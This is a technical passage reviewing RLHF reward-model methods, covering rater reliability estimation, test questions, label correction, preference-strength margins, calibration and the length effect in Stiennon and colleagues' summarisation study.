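3. Set each rater's $q$ to the average $\gamma$ of their labels, pulled slightly towards a prior guess.
4. Recalculate the scores, counting each label in proportion to its $\gamma$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the numbers stop changing.

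In pairs with a score gap of 2, a real judgement favours the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time. A label for that answer gets a $\gamma$ of 0.88 and a label against it gets 0.49. A rater who labels at random produces equal numbers of each, so their $q$ falls from 0.8 to 0.68 in the first round. The $q$ of a rater who always makes a real judgement rises to 0.83. Further rounds widen the gap between them, and no round makes the overall fit worse. Aczel and colleagues designed the method to rank image and text generators, not to train reward models. Two of them disclose that they worked for a company that sells this kind of evaluation.

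Shejole and colleagues use a different model of unreliability. In theirs, a rater's number multiplies the score gap, so the probability of preferring A is

$$\sigma\big(\beta_s(r_A-r_B)\big)$$

Here $\beta_s$ runs from 1 for a good rater, through 0 for a random one, to −1 for someone who systematically chooses the worse answer. The two kinds of formula differ most on pairs where one answer is obviously better. If two raters both choose the better answer 62% of the time when the gap is 1, one who sometimes chooses at random will be right 76% of the time when the gap is 4, while one who is less sensitive to differences in quality, with $\beta_s$ at 0.5, will be right 88% of the time. The first description fits inattentive raters better, and the second fits inexperienced ones better.

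The algorithm again alternates. With the scores fixed, each rater's new number is

$$\beta_s = \frac{\sum_i d_i}{2\sum_i \kappa_i d_i^2}$$

where $d_i$ is the score of the answer the rater chose minus the score of the one they rejected, and $\kappa_i$ is a weight that the algorithm recalculates every round. If the rater contradicts the scores as often as they follow them, the $d_i$ cancel and the rater's number falls to about zero. With the raters' numbers fixed, the best scores are the solution of a set of linear equations. The algorithm then centres the scores and resets their spread, because doubling every score and halving every $\beta_s$ would leave all the predictions unchanged.

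Shejole and colleagues compared the methods on two crowdsourced datasets with independent answers. In one, 4,091 people made 250,249 judgements about which of two photographs showed the older person. In the other, 624 people made 11,763 judgements about which of two passages was harder to read. The table gives the share of pairs that each method's scores put in the right order.

| Method | Ages in photographs | Difficulty of passages |
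|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, all raters equal | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| Shejole and colleagues' algorithm | 79.21% | 69.59% |

The gains are 0.2 points on the first dataset and up to 2 points on the second, about as small as expected from the earlier table of mixed rater groups. The photograph dataset also already excluded raters who failed easy test questions, so there was less to gain.

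Much larger differences appeared after the researchers added simulated spammers, who chose at random, always picked the same side or deliberately chose the worse item. As the spammers' share rose to 44%, the ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking deteriorated substantially, while the methods that estimate reliability held up much better. Those methods could therefore help protect an open crowdsourcing site, but the result is weaker evidence about their value for a team of screened raters.

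These methods are also hard to apply directly to RLHF. Each photograph appeared in about 55 comparisons on average, which gave the algorithm many chances to check one rater against others. A typical answer in a preference dataset appears in only one comparison, so the reward model has to compare raters through features that different answers share.

### When the data can identify good raters

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed list of scores with a neural network. It uses the multiplying formula, with one trust value per rater. Raters can judge entirely different pairs, as long as the comparisons overlap enough to put everything on one scale.

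Even then, two opposite sets of scores and trust values fit the data equally well. Reversing the sign of every score and every trust value leaves all the predicted choices the same, because the two minus signs cancel. The reversed values make careful raters look malicious and malicious raters look careful, and a policy trained on the reversed scores would learn to do the wrong thing.

Collecting more labels of the same kind can't show which version is right. Hosseini and colleagues assume that reliable raters outnumber adversarial ones, and their training method depends on this. The network starts by giving every clip of robot behaviour the same score, so no rater yet looks better than another. The first updates move the scores towards the labels of the larger group, and the trust values separate only after the scores have started to move. In synthetic tests with a reliable majority, the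 method found the correct version about 99% of the time. It also learned good behaviour on four simulated control tasks where ordinary training failed. Both the raters and their errors were simulated.

Few paid raters are likely to choose the worse answer on purpose, but many could share a bias. If most raters favour long answers, long answers will get higher initial scores, and raters who ignore length will appear unreliable. Reweighting then reduces the influence of the labels that could have corrected the mistake. Crowd-BT and its successors would probably have had this problem with the 2019 summarisation raters, most of whom preferred copied sentences.

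The number of labels per rater matters too. In the photograph data, each person made about 61 comparisons. If a rater is right 83% of the time, an estimate of their accuracy from 61 labels has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, even with a perfect answer key. That is enough to spot someone who is guessing, but not to distinguish an 83% rater from an 80% one. In simulations without adversarial raters, Shejole and colleagues found that adding rater weights made methods perform slightly worse when data were sparse, because errors in the weights added noise.

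Similar methods now exist for language models. Hosseini and colleagues describe RE-PO, which estimates how reliable each rater is and how likely each label is to be correct, and uses both estimates to reweight the policy's training.

### Test questions and bonuses

A company can also check its raters by mixing in questions whose answers it knows. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that these questions should have clear answers, because a wrong answer might otherwise reflect a difference of taste. They also argue that the questions should look like all the others, because raters who can spot them may pay attention only to those.

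To find candidates, they ran a reward model over existing preference data and took the pairs on which it was most confident. In the most confident tenth of pairs, the model's choice matched the human label more than 90% of the time on most of the six datasets. They suggest that experts then check the candidates by hand.

They tried this with 90 people on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. Some saw test questions chosen this way, and others saw a common attention check that tells people to select a particular option. With both kinds, people who passed every check were more accurate on the remaining questions than people who failed at least one. The difference was larger for the realistic test questions, so those questions were better for identifying careful raters. The experiment used real raters but did not train a reward model with their labels.

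Easy test questions work well for catching people who click at random. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 16, someone who guesses has a 0.6% chance of passing, while someone who gets 95% right has a 0.3% chance of failing. But it would take more than 150 questions to distinguish a rater who is right on 83% of ordinary pairs from one who is right on 77%. Because a reward model selects the candidate questions, raters who share its biases may also find the test easier, so the experts' check is important.

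Pay can give raters a reason to be careful in the first place. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare a fixed bonus for passing a quality check with pay that rises steadily with measured quality. They measure both against an ideal contract under which the company can see exactly how carefully each rater works. As the number of checked labels $n$ grows, the company's shortfall from this ideal shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$ with a bonus and $1/n$ with steadily rising pay. Checking four times as many labels cuts the shortfall by a little more than half with a bonus and by three quarters with steadily rising pay.

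The bonus does worse because better monitoring also lets raters see how little care they need to pass. Those well above the pass mark can relax until they are just above it, whereas with steadily rising pay, extra care always earns something. These results come from a mathematical model in which raters weigh money against effort. They don't show how much a bonus would improve actual raters' labels or the resulting reward model.

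The same paper proposes checking raters for consistency with themselves instead of comparing them with an expert. This avoids penalising people whose tastes differ from the expert's. But it would not catch a rater who reliably picks the longer answer.

### Using a few clean labels

The remaining option is to pay for a small number of very good labels, from experts or repeated judgements, and use them to correct the rest. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lets the probability of a wrong label vary between answers, since some are much harder to judge than others. It works on single answers that raters have marked good (1) or bad (0).

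A small network first estimates two probabilities for each answer: $\mu$, that a good answer gets a bad label, and $\nu$, that a bad answer gets a good one. The method then converts the observed label $r$ into a corrected value:

$$\hat r = \frac{r-\nu}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

If both probabilities are 0.2, a good label becomes 1.33 and a bad one −0.33. A truly good answer gets a good label 80% of the time, so its corrected value averages 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1. A truly bad answer averages 0. Both averages are correct, so the correction removes bias, but it adds noise because individual values are more extreme than the original labels.

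The clean labels allow the network to estimate $\mu$ and $\nu$. Training adjusts these estimates until the corrected labels on similar answers resemble the clean ones as closely as possible. The method measures the resemblance by optimal transport, the least total change needed to turn one collection of labelled answers into the other. The reward model then trains with a loss corrected in the same way. If the estimated probabilities are right, this loss equals, on average, the loss on perfect labels.

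Pan and colleagues tested this on three public datasets, keeping 5% of the training labels clean and corrupting the rest. They measured $R^2$, the share of the variation in the clean test labels that the reward model explains. A negative value means the model does worse than always predicting the average.

| Dataset | No correction | Best other method | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.187 | 0.291 | 0.343 |
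| UltraFeedback | 0.383 | 0.470 | 0.483 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.652 | 0.771 | 0.803 |

CleanRM's improvement over no correction is large, and its lead over the best of the 20 other methods is between 0.013 and 0.052. It also had the lowest squared error on all three datasets, but several other methods had a lower average absolute error. The main comparison doesn't include a reward model trained only on the clean 5%, which would be a useful baseline because every method started from an already trained reward model that might have needed only a few good labels.

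The errors were simulated, and the "clean" labels were the datasets' original ones, including any mistakes in them. The simulation also made the error rate vary between answers, as CleanRM assumes, so it is unsurprising that replacing the separate estimates with a single error rate for all answers reduced $R^2$ on HelpSteer from 0.343 to 0.100. Real errors may follow a pattern that is harder to learn from so few examples.

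Clean labels could still reveal errors that ordinary raters share, which voting and estimated trust can't. Suppose ordinary raters mark answers with dead links as "good", but the experts who supply the clean labels follow the links. Comparing the two sets of labels would show that a "good" label on such an answer is often wrong, even if every ordinary rater agreed on it. This works only if the clean set contains enough answers with links and the experts don't share the ordinary raters' habit. CleanRM would also have to be extended to correct comparisons between two answers, which Pan and colleagues leave to future work.

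## Do stated confidence and predicted probabilities mean what they say?

Asking raters how sure they are takes less work than inferring it from their choices. But on the nine-point scale that Stiennon and colleagues used, the same mark may mean 95% sure from one rater and 65% from another. The researchers therefore set a separate cut-off for each rater, the confidence level above which they expected 80% of the rater's labels to match the researchers' own. This gives overconfident raters higher cut-offs than cautious ones.

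The team trained 3 to 10 versions of each reward model from different random starting points, because the starting values and the order of the data affected the result. They kept the version that did best on validation comparisons whose labels were above the cut-off.

Cleaner labels make it easier to tell better versions of a reward model from worse ones. Suppose that researchers are always right and that two versions choose correctly on 80% and 78% of pairs. The expected difference in their measured accuracy is 0.9 points if 73% of the labels are correct, and 1.2 points if 80% are. But filtering the labels to make them cleaner also shrinks the test set, so under these assumptions it helps only if at least 59% of the labels remain. Filtering also favours clear-cut pairs, so being better at close calls has little effect on a version's measured accuracy.

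A full test of rater calibration would compare stated confidence with agreement at every point on the scale. A cut-off can hide differences between the scores it groups together. If a rater is right on 90% of the labels marked 9 and 70% of an equal number marked 8, the average is 80%, but an 8 is much weaker evidence than a 9.

### What stated strength predicts

Bai and colleagues asked raters how strongly they preferred the chosen answer, which is not quite the same as how sure they were. They then dropped the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equal, which can change what the reward model learns about a pair. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer A, 10 of them only weakly, and 40 prefer B, 30 of them only weakly. Dropping the weak preferences leaves 50 labels for A and 10 for B. The share favouring A rises from 60% to 83%, and the score gap that fits it rises from 0.41 to 1.61.

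Raters' stated strength of preference carries information. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open language models, describes more than a million comparisons in which raters chose the better of two answers and graded it significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (or unsure). The final helpfulness reward model predicted 80.7% of the choices with the strongest grade and 54.7% of those with the weakest. Raters also agreed more often when the answers were more distinct. As the chat models improved, the share of choices with the weakest grade rose sharply.

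A more direct test is whether some raters' strong preferences predict another rater's choice. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) tested this in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, using HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which several people judged each pair of answers on a scale from −3 to 3. They set one rater's judgement aside and looked at pairs on which all the others chose the same answer. When the others' average preference strength was 1.5 or less, the remaining rater agreed with them 96.4% of the time. When it was higher, the remaining rater agreed in all 3,929 cases.

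Perfect agreement on that scale is suspicious. The related HelpSteer2 dataset was filtered before release to remove pairs with high disagreement, and similar filtering may have happened here. If it removed every pair on which two ratings differed by more than two points, no rater could have opposed two others whose average strength was above 1.5. We could then learn nothing from the 100% agreement about what a strong rating means. Khorasani and colleagues conclude only that strength predicts agreement, not that raters' confidence is calibrated or that the steps on the scale are equal.

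### Putting strength into the loss

The most direct way to use strength is to require a larger score gap when the preference is stronger. *Llama 2* does this by subtracting a margin $m$ inside the usual loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}}-m)$$

With a margin of 3, a score gap of 3 gives a loss of 0.69, the same as a gap of 0 gives without a margin, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Meta's researchers tried two sets of margins on the helpfulness reward model.

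| Rater's grade | Small / large margin | Accuracy, no margin | Accuracy, small margin | Accuracy, large margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 / 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 0.67 / 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 0.33 / 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 / 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

Adding a margin raises overall accuracy by half a point at most. The gain is largest on the easiest pairs, and the larger margin slightly lowers accuracy on the hardest ones. Lambert reports that the Llama 3 team dropped the margin because its benefit diminished with scale, and that margins have not become standard. Most teams still reduce a graded preference to a chosen and a rejected answer.

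Margins also change what a score gap means. Suppose 73% of raters prefer A, so that the ordinary loss gives a gap of 1. If every label carries a margin of 1, whichever answer it favours, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1.65. With a margin of 3, it is lowest at 3.54, which corresponds to a 97% preference under the Bradley–Terry formula. *Llama 2* reports a similar shift, with margins pushing scores towards two extremes, and suggests more work on reward calibration because reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes.

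Wang and colleagues calculated preference strength from the score gaps of ten reward models instead of asking raters. Margins alone helped only slightly on the pairs with the strongest preferences, whose score gaps were already large. Adding a margin to all the data helped more, and on strong preferences margins worked best when combined with soft labels.

A soft label replaces "A is better" with a probability $t$ that A is better:

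$$\text{loss} = -t\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)-(1-t)\log\sigma(r_B-r_A)$$

The loss is lowest when the reward model predicts $t$. If "slightly better" means 60%, the target score gap is 0.41, and if "significantly better" means 95%, it is 2.94. Unlike a margin, a soft label keeps the link between score gaps and probabilities, but only if the chosen percentages are right. Label smoothing is the special case in which every pair gets the same percentage.

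The percentages can also come from raters' votes. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model on the majority choice for each pair and another on every rater's choice separately. For the second model, a three-to-one vote acts like a soft label of 75%. On MultiPref, which has four raters per pair, training on every vote lowered the average predicted preference from 79% to 67% on pairs where raters agreed. Accuracy fell from 66.3% to 64.8% on MultiPref and from 68.3% to 67.8% on HelpSteer2. With 500 test pairs in each dataset, these drops could be due to chance, but there is no sign of a gain.

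An ordinal model treats the grades as ordered but not necessarily equally spaced. It adds random noise to the score gap and uses cut-points to turn the total into a grade. Suppose the cut-points are −1.5, 0 and 1.5, and A scores 1 point more than B. If the noise is the same as in the Bradley–Terry model, the ordinal model predicts that raters will call A much better 38% of the time, A slightly better 35%, B slightly better 19% and B much better 8%. Training can fit the cut-points along with the scores. The seven-level reward model that Afsharrad and colleagues tested with random labels also learns from ordered grades.

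Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model with fixed cut-points for ties, slight preferences and significant preferences. It correctly predicted 66.4% of choices on MultiPref and 68.4% on HelpSteer2, each 0.1 percentage points more than the ordinary model trained on majority choices. The two models also differed in other ways, so even this tiny gain may not come from the graded preferences.

Khorasani and colleagues tested margins in DPO, which needs no separate reward model. A public reward model judged the results, rather than people. On 800 prompts, a 1-billion-parameter policy trained with margins beat one trained without them 50.6% of the time. For an 8-billion-parameter policy, the figure was 54.8% (95% interval 51.4% to 58.2%). Each figure comes from a single training run, and the interval doesn't cover differences between runs.

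The complete method reached 65.3% with the larger policy. It also adjusts for answer length and learns a separate scale for each prompt, which is meant to account for preferences being more uncertain on some prompts. Without the learned scale, it reached 56.6%. SimPO, an existing method that adjusts for length but ignores stated strength, reached 58.9%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from something other than the raters' grades.

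### When raters use the scale differently

Using either fixed margins or soft labels assumes that all raters mean the same thing by "significantly better". Suppose raters split evenly between A and B, but those who choose A habitually write "slightly better" and those who choose B habitually write "significantly better". With *Llama 2*'s large margins of 1 and 3, the loss is lowest when B scores 1 point more than A, which implies that 73% of raters prefer B. Soft labels of 60% and 95% would imply 68%. One might want the second group's preference to count for more if its members care more, but if they just like to use the top of the scale, the reward model's preference for B only reflects that habit.

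Comparing strengths only within one rater's judgements avoids this problem. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, rank each rater's comparisons from strongest to weakest and train the reward model to put the score gaps in the same order. For two comparisons by one rater, with gaps $s_1$ for the stronger preference and $s_2$ for the weaker one, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1}-\log\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}$$

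The first term rewards a larger gap for the stronger preference, and the 1 in each denominator represents a gap of zero, which both preferences should exceed. A rater who calls half of all pairs "clear" and one who calls only a tenth "clear" can therefore contribute on equal terms. With only one comparison, the loss becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

On MultiPref, where raters marked each preference as clear or slight, the method raised accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 by 0.6 points. The gain was not statistically significant over 30 training runs with different splits of the data (p = 0.41). Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that self-reported strength is noisy and that too few rankings could include both clear and slight preferences. Ranking pairs by how many of the four raters agreed raised accuracy by 3.0 points, which is good evidence that preference strength is useful if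 one can measure it. But ranking by agreement takes four labels per pair, and the experiment doesn't show whether single labels on four times as many pairs would have done better.

They also tried response times, since people often decide faster when their preference is stronger. This worked in simulations, matching ordinary training with 61–83% of the usual data. It did poorly on MultiPref, perhaps because raters also spent time justifying their choices and filling in other fields.

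*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) proposes asking raters which of two preferences is stronger, so they don't have to put a number on either. If a rater prefers A to B more strongly than C to D, the model's current score gap between C and D becomes the margin for A over B. Training needs some care, because margins that depend on the model's own scores can grow without limit and make the loss unstable.

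### How Bai and colleagues tested their reward model

Bai and colleagues held back 35% of their main dataset, about 49,000 comparisons, to test calibration, instead of the usual 5%.

The calibration plot groups test pairs with similar score gaps and compares how often raters in each group chose the higher-scoring answer with the rate the logistic curve predicts.

The reward model trained only on helpfulness data followed the curve very closely. The one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly under-confident, meaning that raters chose the higher-scoring answer a little more often than the score gap implied. If the shortfall were the same at every gap, multiplying all the scores by a constant slightly above 1 would correct it without changing any ranking.

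The reward model was less well calibrated at high scores, which Bai and colleagues attribute to a shortage of very good answers in the training data. RLHF trains the policy to produce answers that score in that range, so they collected new comparisons from their latest models and retrained. They also found that accuracy on pairs where both answers scored above a threshold fell as the threshold rose. This alone doesn't show poor calibration, because a calibrated model should be right on only 55% of pairs of excellent answers whose scores differ by 0.2 points.

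The plot covers only comparisons from the same raters, and it excludes the weakest preferences because the dataset excludes them. *Llama 2* also describes its reward models as well calibrated, based on a test in which three people rated each answer on a seven-point scale and the average reward score rose with the rating. This shows that higher scores go with better-rated answers, but not that a gap of 1 between two scores means a 73% chance that the higher-scored answer is preferred.

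A calibration plot can also look good because large errors cancel out. Suppose a group of pairs has a score gap of 1.1, which predicts a 75% preference for the higher-scoring answer. If 95% of raters prefer that answer on half of the pairs and 55% on the other half, the average is 75%. The plot then shows no error, even though the model is underconfident about the first half and overconfident about the second.

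### Pairs that divide raters

Zhang and colleagues found evidence of this kind of error. They looked for pairs where raters preferred different answers, excluding those where no rater had more than a slight preference. These pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. They then read samples of these pairs and sorted them by likely cause. A pair could have several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

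| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors and made-up content | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% |
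| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal over the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement between raters comes from individual preferences rather than mistakes. For example, when someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer was 356 words long and the other was 53, and raters could reasonably prefer either.

The researchers may be right, but their method can't establish it. If two answers differ greatly in length, a disagreement over them will look like a difference in taste even if one rater misread the question. The researchers also agreed only moderately with each other when sorting the disagreements (kappa of about 0.59). Their table gives plausible reasons for disagreement, but putting an upper limit on how much of it is taste would require showing raters the same pairs again, which they didn't do.

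Zhang and colleagues found that an ordinary reward model's preferences were about as decisive on pairs of answers that divided raters as on pairs they agreed on, even when the model trained on every rater's choice. Whatever the cause of the disagreement, the model should give divided pairs smaller score gaps. On pairs that most raters called a tie, the model trained on majority choices still gave the higher-scoring answer a 66% chance of being preferred, on average.

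They also measured how well score gaps identify strongly divided pairs. If score gaps reflected disagreement, a randomly chosen divided pair would usually have a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed pair. For six ordinary reward models trained by the researchers and two large public ones, this happened between 40% and 49% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. This is probably because answers have to differ a lot before people feel strongly in opposite directions. A long, heavily formatted answer and a short one differ in many ways that can affect their scores, but a single score per answer can't show that people weigh those differences in opposite ways.

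Their alternative predicts an average score for each answer and how much raters disagree about it. This let them pick out the divided pair 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, while staying about as accurate as an ordinary model. A version that predicts the full spread of ratings reached 65% on HelpSteer2. The improvement is modest, but it would let a developer treat the most divisive pairs differently during training.

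### Right about raters and wrong about the answer

Calibration compares predictions with what raters choose, so it can't reveal mistakes that raters share, such as a preference for answers with dead links.

The US election question from Bai and colleagues' tests is harder to classify. One answer admits ignorance and suggests a Google search. The other is fluent but wrong, claims to be based on that search, and names a government website. The reward model scored the second answer much higher, which was its worst error in the set.

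Bai and colleagues suggest that the reward model scored the fluent answer higher only because human-written text was unfamiliar. If so, their raters would mostly choose the honest answer, and the large score gap is a calibration failure that more comparisons involving human-written text could help correct. But if most raters would also choose the fluent answer, the gap could be an accurate prediction of their choice, and more comparisons would reinforce the mistake unless the raters checked the facts. Showing the pair to a few dozen raters would help determine which case applies.

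A third possibility is that some raters would spot the errors and still prefer the second answer, because they find "I don't know" unhelpful. Their labels would then reflect how much they think honesty should count, and a calibration plot can't assess that judgement.

### Why the size of the scores matters

RLHF depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, because the policy earns its score minus the KL penalty. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model, the policy that does best under this rule is

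$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy depends on the scores and $\beta$ only through the ratio $r/\beta$, so halving every score has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give answer A or answer B, A scores 1 point more than B, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The best policy chooses A with odds of $e^2$ to 1, or 88% of the time. If all the scores halve, the odds fall to $e$ to 1 and the policy chooses A 73% of the time. Raising $\beta$ to 1 with the original scores also gives 73%.

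This matters more when the penalty is stronger. If each model had still moved the same distance from its starting model, halving the scores would have raised the average penalty in Stiennon and colleagues' larger run from 0.7 points to the equivalent of 1.4. Bai and colleagues' penalty would have risen only from under 0.1 to the equivalent of under 0.2.

A developer can correct a uniform change in scale by adjusting $\beta$, but most of the distortions described here are uneven. If every label carries a margin of 3, a gap of 1 grows to 3.54 but a gap of 2 grows only to 4.86, so no single $\beta$ restores both. Flipped labels shrink large gaps the most, and can lower the measured calibration error while doing so. A team that changes its labels or its loss therefore needs to retune the KL penalty, and a comparison of two reward models at the same $\beta$ can partly reflect differences in the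 scale of their scores.

Even perfectly calibrated scores may not be the right reward. Raising an answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to 73% earns the policy one point, and so does raising it from 88% to 95%. Bai and colleagues used the score directly as the reward for simplicity and because earlier work had, but they acknowledge that there is no good reason to do so. They expect that punishing bad answers more heavily might work better, since it could improve the policy's worst outputs.

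## Did RLHF beat supervised training in Stiennon et al.'s summarisation study?

Raters clearly preferred the RLHF models' summaries to those of the SFT models, even one ten times as large. But the RLHF models also learned from thousands of hours of trained raters' work, while the SFT models learned only from the summaries that Reddit users wrote for their own posts. The comparison therefore tests the effect of better data as well as a different training method.

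Stiennon and colleagues began with about 3 million Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary, or TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"). They removed duplicates, long posts and posts from forums that the general public would struggle to follow, and kept only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, which are words or parts of words. They set aside about 5% of the remaining 123,169 posts for testing. They trained SFT models with 1.3, 3, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters to imitate the summaries.

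The two RLHF policies, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, started from the SFT models of the same size. Each had a reward model of matching size, trained on 64,832 comparisons. PPO then trained each policy for a million episodes of one summary each, with a KL coefficient of 0.05. This stage needs posts but no human-written summaries, so it could use 287,790 posts, including many whose own summaries were too short or too long for SFT. PPO training took about 320 GPU-days for the larger policy.

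In the main test, raters compared a model's summary with the reference summary, which the post's author had written. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summary to the reference 61% of the time, and the 13-billion-parameter SFT model's summary 43% of the time. OpenAI's blog post about the study, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, reports 70% for the larger RLHF model.

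These figures compare RLHF and SFT summaries with the same opponent rather than with each other, but the Bradley–Terry formula can estimate the result of a direct comparison. The small RLHF model won 61% of its comparisons and the large SFT model won 43%, which implies that raters would prefer the small RLHF model to the large SFT model about 67% of the time. The estimate for the larger RLHF model against the same SFT model is 76%.

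Other teams have since found similar gains on the same Reddit data, using language models as judges. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt the whole procedure with open models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and found that RLHF improved the summaries, with larger gains for larger models. In *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025), GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's summaries to the SFT model's 70% of the time for a 2.8-billion-parameter model and 68% for a 7-billion-parameter one. A reward model preferred them 66% and 64% of the time, respectively. The result is therefore easy to reproduce, although the SFT models in such tests still learn from Reddit users' summaries.

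### What was better about the summaries

Raters also scored summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The larger RLHF model scored 7 for overall quality on 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the SFT model of the same size and 23% for the reference summaries. Stiennon and colleagues report that RLHF models did better on all four measures, especially coverage. Coherence was high for every model, so there was less room to improve it.

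One post came from a woman with two jobs who forgot to give one boss her schedule from the other, and so got no shifts that week. The SFT model wrote that she had "been scheduled for the wrong week". Its summary scored 5 for accuracy, 3 for coverage and 3 overall. The RLHF model correctly wrote that she was not scheduled, and included that she considered this a serious mistake and wanted to know how to redeem herself. Its summary scored 7 for accuracy, 6 for coverage and 5 overall, one point below the woman's own summary. On another post, the SFT model repeated the title almost word for word and got 2 overall, while the RLHF model got 7. On a third, in which a woman complained about her boyfriend's video gaming, both models got full marks on every measure.

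At 6.7 billion parameters, 46% of the word pairs in the RLHF summaries also appeared in the post in the same order, compared with 49% for SFT, so the improvement didn't come from copying. The RLHF models also scored slightly lower than SFT on ROUGE, an automatic measure of how much a summary's wording overlaps with the reference. This is unsurprising because only SFT trains a model to reproduce the references.

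### How much of the gain was length?

RLHF made the summaries longer. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) report that the larger RLHF model's summaries averaged 33 words, compared with 25 for the matching SFT model and 27 for the reference summaries. OpenAI says that its raters tended to prefer longer summaries and that the models adapted by writing up to the maximum length allowed.

To control for summary length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts the rater's choice from which models wrote the two summaries and the log ratio of their lengths. Setting the log ratio to zero gives the predicted preference between summaries of equal length. With this adjustment, the larger RLHF model's win rate over the reference summaries falls from 70% to about 65%.

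The researchers also say that length explains about a third of the gap between RLHF and SFT at this size. Adjusting for length lowers the RLHF model's win rate by only 5 points, but it also raises the win rate of the SFT model, whose summaries were shorter than the references. The word counts allow a rough check. In the regression, the fall from 70% to 65% means that being 22% longer raised the RLHF model's log-odds of winning by 0.23. At the same rate, being 9% shorter lowered the SFT model's log-odds by about 0.11, or its win rate by 3 points. If the SFT model's unadjusted win rate was 43%, the same as the 13-billion-parameter model's, the adjustment shrinks the gap from 27 points to 19, or by nearly a third.

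It is debatable whether all of this length effect should be subtracted. A longer summary can cover more of the post, and coverage is where RLHF helped most, so some of the effect is probably a real improvement. But the reward model undervalued edits that made a summary shorter, so some of the extra length may have raised the model's score more than it helped the reader. Either way, most of RLHF's advantage remains. When the researchers grouped summaries by length, the RLHF model beat the SFT model at every length.

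The 48-token limit probably helped keep the length effect this small. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and Goyal (2023) studied RLHF in three other settings, including dialogue and answering questions from the web, and found that most of the increase in reward came from longer answers. A reward for length alone reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over SFT. A similar gain in win rate can therefore be much weaker evidence of better quality when answer length isn't limited.

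### From Reddit to the news

Stiennon and colleagues also had their Reddit-trained models summarise CNN and Daily Mail articles without further training. Raters scored the summaries from 1 to 7. The table's last column shows how much the score rose, on average, with each extra 100 characters among summaries from the same source.

| Source of the news summaries | Average length (characters) | Average score | Gain per 100 characters |
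|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on Reddit, 6.7B | 127 | 4.41 | 0.38 |
| No fine-tuning, 6.7B | 142 | 4.60 | 0.30 |
| RLHF on Reddit, 6.7B | 175 | 5.25 | 0.87 |
| SFT on news, 6.7B | 300 | 5.40 | 0.37 |
| Human-written references | 314 | 5.54 | 0.14 |
| T5, an 11B model fine-tuned on news | 316 | 5.92 | 0.30 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 | 0.34 |

A model trained with RLHF on Reddit posts summarised news almost as well as a model trained on news summaries, and its summaries were little more than half as long. Even the smaller RLHF model scored 4.86, well above the larger model trained on Reddit with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT on Reddit did slightly worse than no fine-tuning, though the model without fine-tuning was given example summaries in its prompt.

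Length again explains part of the 0.84-point gap, roughly a fifth to a half. If the Reddit SFT model's summaries were as long as the RLHF model's, they would gain 0.18 points if scores rose with length at the SFT model's rate, or 0.42 at the RLHF model's.

OpenAI goes further and says that, after controlling for length, the larger RLHF model's news summaries score higher than the human-written references. This result depends on the method of adjustment. If the RLHF summaries were extended to 314 characters, the rate at which their scores rise with length would put them at 6.46, far above the references. But that length is more than four standard deviations above the model's usual output, so the estimate is a guess about summaries it almost never wrote. If the references were instead cut to 175 characters, their own rate would lower their score only to 5.35, still slightly above the RLHF model's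 5.25.

The references are also easy to beat. The researchers examined 20 of the 143 cases in which raters had strongly preferred the article's first three sentences to the reference. In 13 of them the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. This is probably because the references were written as "highlights" for news sites, where readers could already see the headline.

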